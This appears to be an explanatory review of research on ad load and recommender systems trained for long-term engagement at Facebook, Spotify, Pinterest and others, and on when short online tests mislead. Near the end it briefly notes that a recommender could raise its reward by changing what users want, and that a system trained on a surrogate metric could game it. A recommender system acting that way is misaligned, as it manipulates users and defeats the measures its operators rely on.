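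Ads seem to reduce Facebook use relatively little. Since 2013 the company has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, who made up 0.5% of the total when Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied them in 2022. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site, but both groups valued it about equally. The median amount they asked for to give it up for a month was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without. The study would probably have detected a difference of more than $3.18. However, it surveyed only active users, so it would have missed anyone the ads had already driven away. Five of its seven authors also worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research.

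*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly weak response to ad load in an experiment run without Meta's involvement. The researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the ads for some users raised their active time by only 6% over six weeks, and the effect on overall engagement stayed small over 19 weeks. For other users, the extension replaced their ads with ones chosen for different people, and their active time fell by 13% in the long run. That drop fits Google's finding that ad quality matters, and the results together suggest that showing a lot of ads is not necessarily short-sighted.

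### Recommenders trained on later behaviour

A recommender system usually ranks items by the chance of an immediate response, such as a click. One of the largest published gains from optimising for longer-term outcomes comes from podcast recommendations at Spotify. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a one-week randomised test in twelve markets. The control system was designed to maximise first listens, while the long-term system also predicted how much people would keep listening to a show.

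In a made-up example, 10% of users would try one podcast, and those who did would listen for an average of 20 minutes over the next 60 days. Only 6% would try a second podcast, but they would average 60 minutes. Recommending the first podcast therefore yields 2 minutes of listening per user, and recommending the second yields 3.6. In the real test, the long-term system produced fewer first listens, so a company that judged it by that metric would have rejected it, even though it increased a measure of listening over 60 days by 81%.

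*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method that predicts long-term listening to a new podcast and updates the prediction as early results come in, because waiting 60 days to judge each one is impractical. Spotify tested this method on hundreds of millions of users over two months, then adopted it for podcast recommendations.

An experiment by Pinterest engineers comes closer to isolating the effect of the horizon. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ranking videos in a test on 40 million users. One always picked the video the user was most likely to save. The other used reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum of the probabilities of a save over the rest of the session, and its state included the user's reactions to recent recommendations. The second system increased videos watched by 8.85%, watches of at least 10 seconds by 15.81%, and saves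 by 3.69%.

Saves per video watched therefore fell by almost 5%, even though total saves rose. This would be expected from a system that gives up some immediate reward to keep the session going. The horizon was still short, because with a discount factor of 0.75 a save ten videos later counts for about 6% of an immediate one, and the reward leaves out everything after the session. The experiment cannot show whether people came back more often.

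Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked at return visits to Pinterest. Their systems predict a user's immediate response and also what the user will do afterwards, such as saving or downloading other images. Adding these later actions to the ranking of notifications raised weekly active users by about 0.11% compared with a system that predicted only immediate engagement. The same change on the page of related images raised sessions containing a meaningful action by 0.15%.

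The same team also tried a proxy that penalised images people opened and closed again within a second. The first version improved overall results on the home page, but longer measurement showed retention worsening among less regular users. These users appear to decide faster, so the one-second limit counted some of their useful visits as failures. The team lowered the limit to half a second for them, and in a month-long test the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both regular and less regular users.

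Effects on retention tend to be so small that they are hard to detect even in large tests. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a long-term objective raised weekly retention by 0.021% at the Chinese video service Kuaishou, in a test that gave the new system to 20% of users.

Smaller companies may not be able to tell whether such a change worked. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports a test of one on a Japanese job-matching site, with about 20,000 users in each group. Users who rarely heard from recruiters were more likely to leave, so the new system showed them to recruiters more often. The odds of leaving were about 4% lower than with a system that only maximised matches, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Roughly two thirds of the users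 in each group also appeared in the other group's rankings, which probably diluted any effect.

Apart from the null result in job matching, these results are all successes, reported by companies that chose which outcomes to measure and which tests to publish. The new systems often differed from the old ones in more than their horizon. RecoMind, for example, had extra training in a simulator.

Users are not necessarily better off when they use a service more, either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work in which time spent on a service was only weakly related to how much people valued it. With a longer horizon, a recommender could even earn more reward by changing what its users want, as the simulated news recommender did.

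### When a short test gives the right answer

Two-week tests would be much less useful if their results often reversed later. Sigerson and colleagues discussed this with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that such reversals are rare. Researchers at Netflix compared decisions based on two weeks of data with decisions based on two months in 200 tests, and the two decisions matched 95% of the time. Microsoft could not find a test in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the other direction.

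The size of an effect changes over time more often than its direction does. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the badges were still worth having.

Sigerson and colleagues also collected cases in which early results were misleading. Most involve the quality or relevance of what users see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
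|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook switches off ranking penalties for clickbait and other poor content | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
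| Bing deliberately makes its search results worse | More effort spent refining searches | People return less often |

In each case, users probably needed time to notice the change in quality and adjust their habits, as they did with Google's ads. If Facebook and YouTube had judged these changes by early use alone, they would have rejected both, even though the changes later increased use.

The 95% agreement at Netflix is reassuring only for the first two months. The clickbait experiment's results still looked good after one month but had reversed by two years. Long tests are also not a fair sample, because companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large and save their longest tests for the most important changes. However, the experts thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

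A surrogate is an early measure that a company uses to predict a long-run result. The experts found that the simplest surrogate, the early value of the long-run measure itself, is often hard to beat. More elaborate predictions built from users' ordinary behaviour can be badly wrong, because factors such as free time affect how active people are both now and later. In Pandora's 21-month experiment, such predictions sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

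A surrogate can also stop predicting long-term outcomes once a company starts to optimise it. If past changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60, a team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, without giving them any lasting reason to return. A system trained on the surrogate might learn to do the same. The experts advised running at least a few long experiments to check the surrogate, and warned that a surrogate that works for notifications may fail for changes to ranking.
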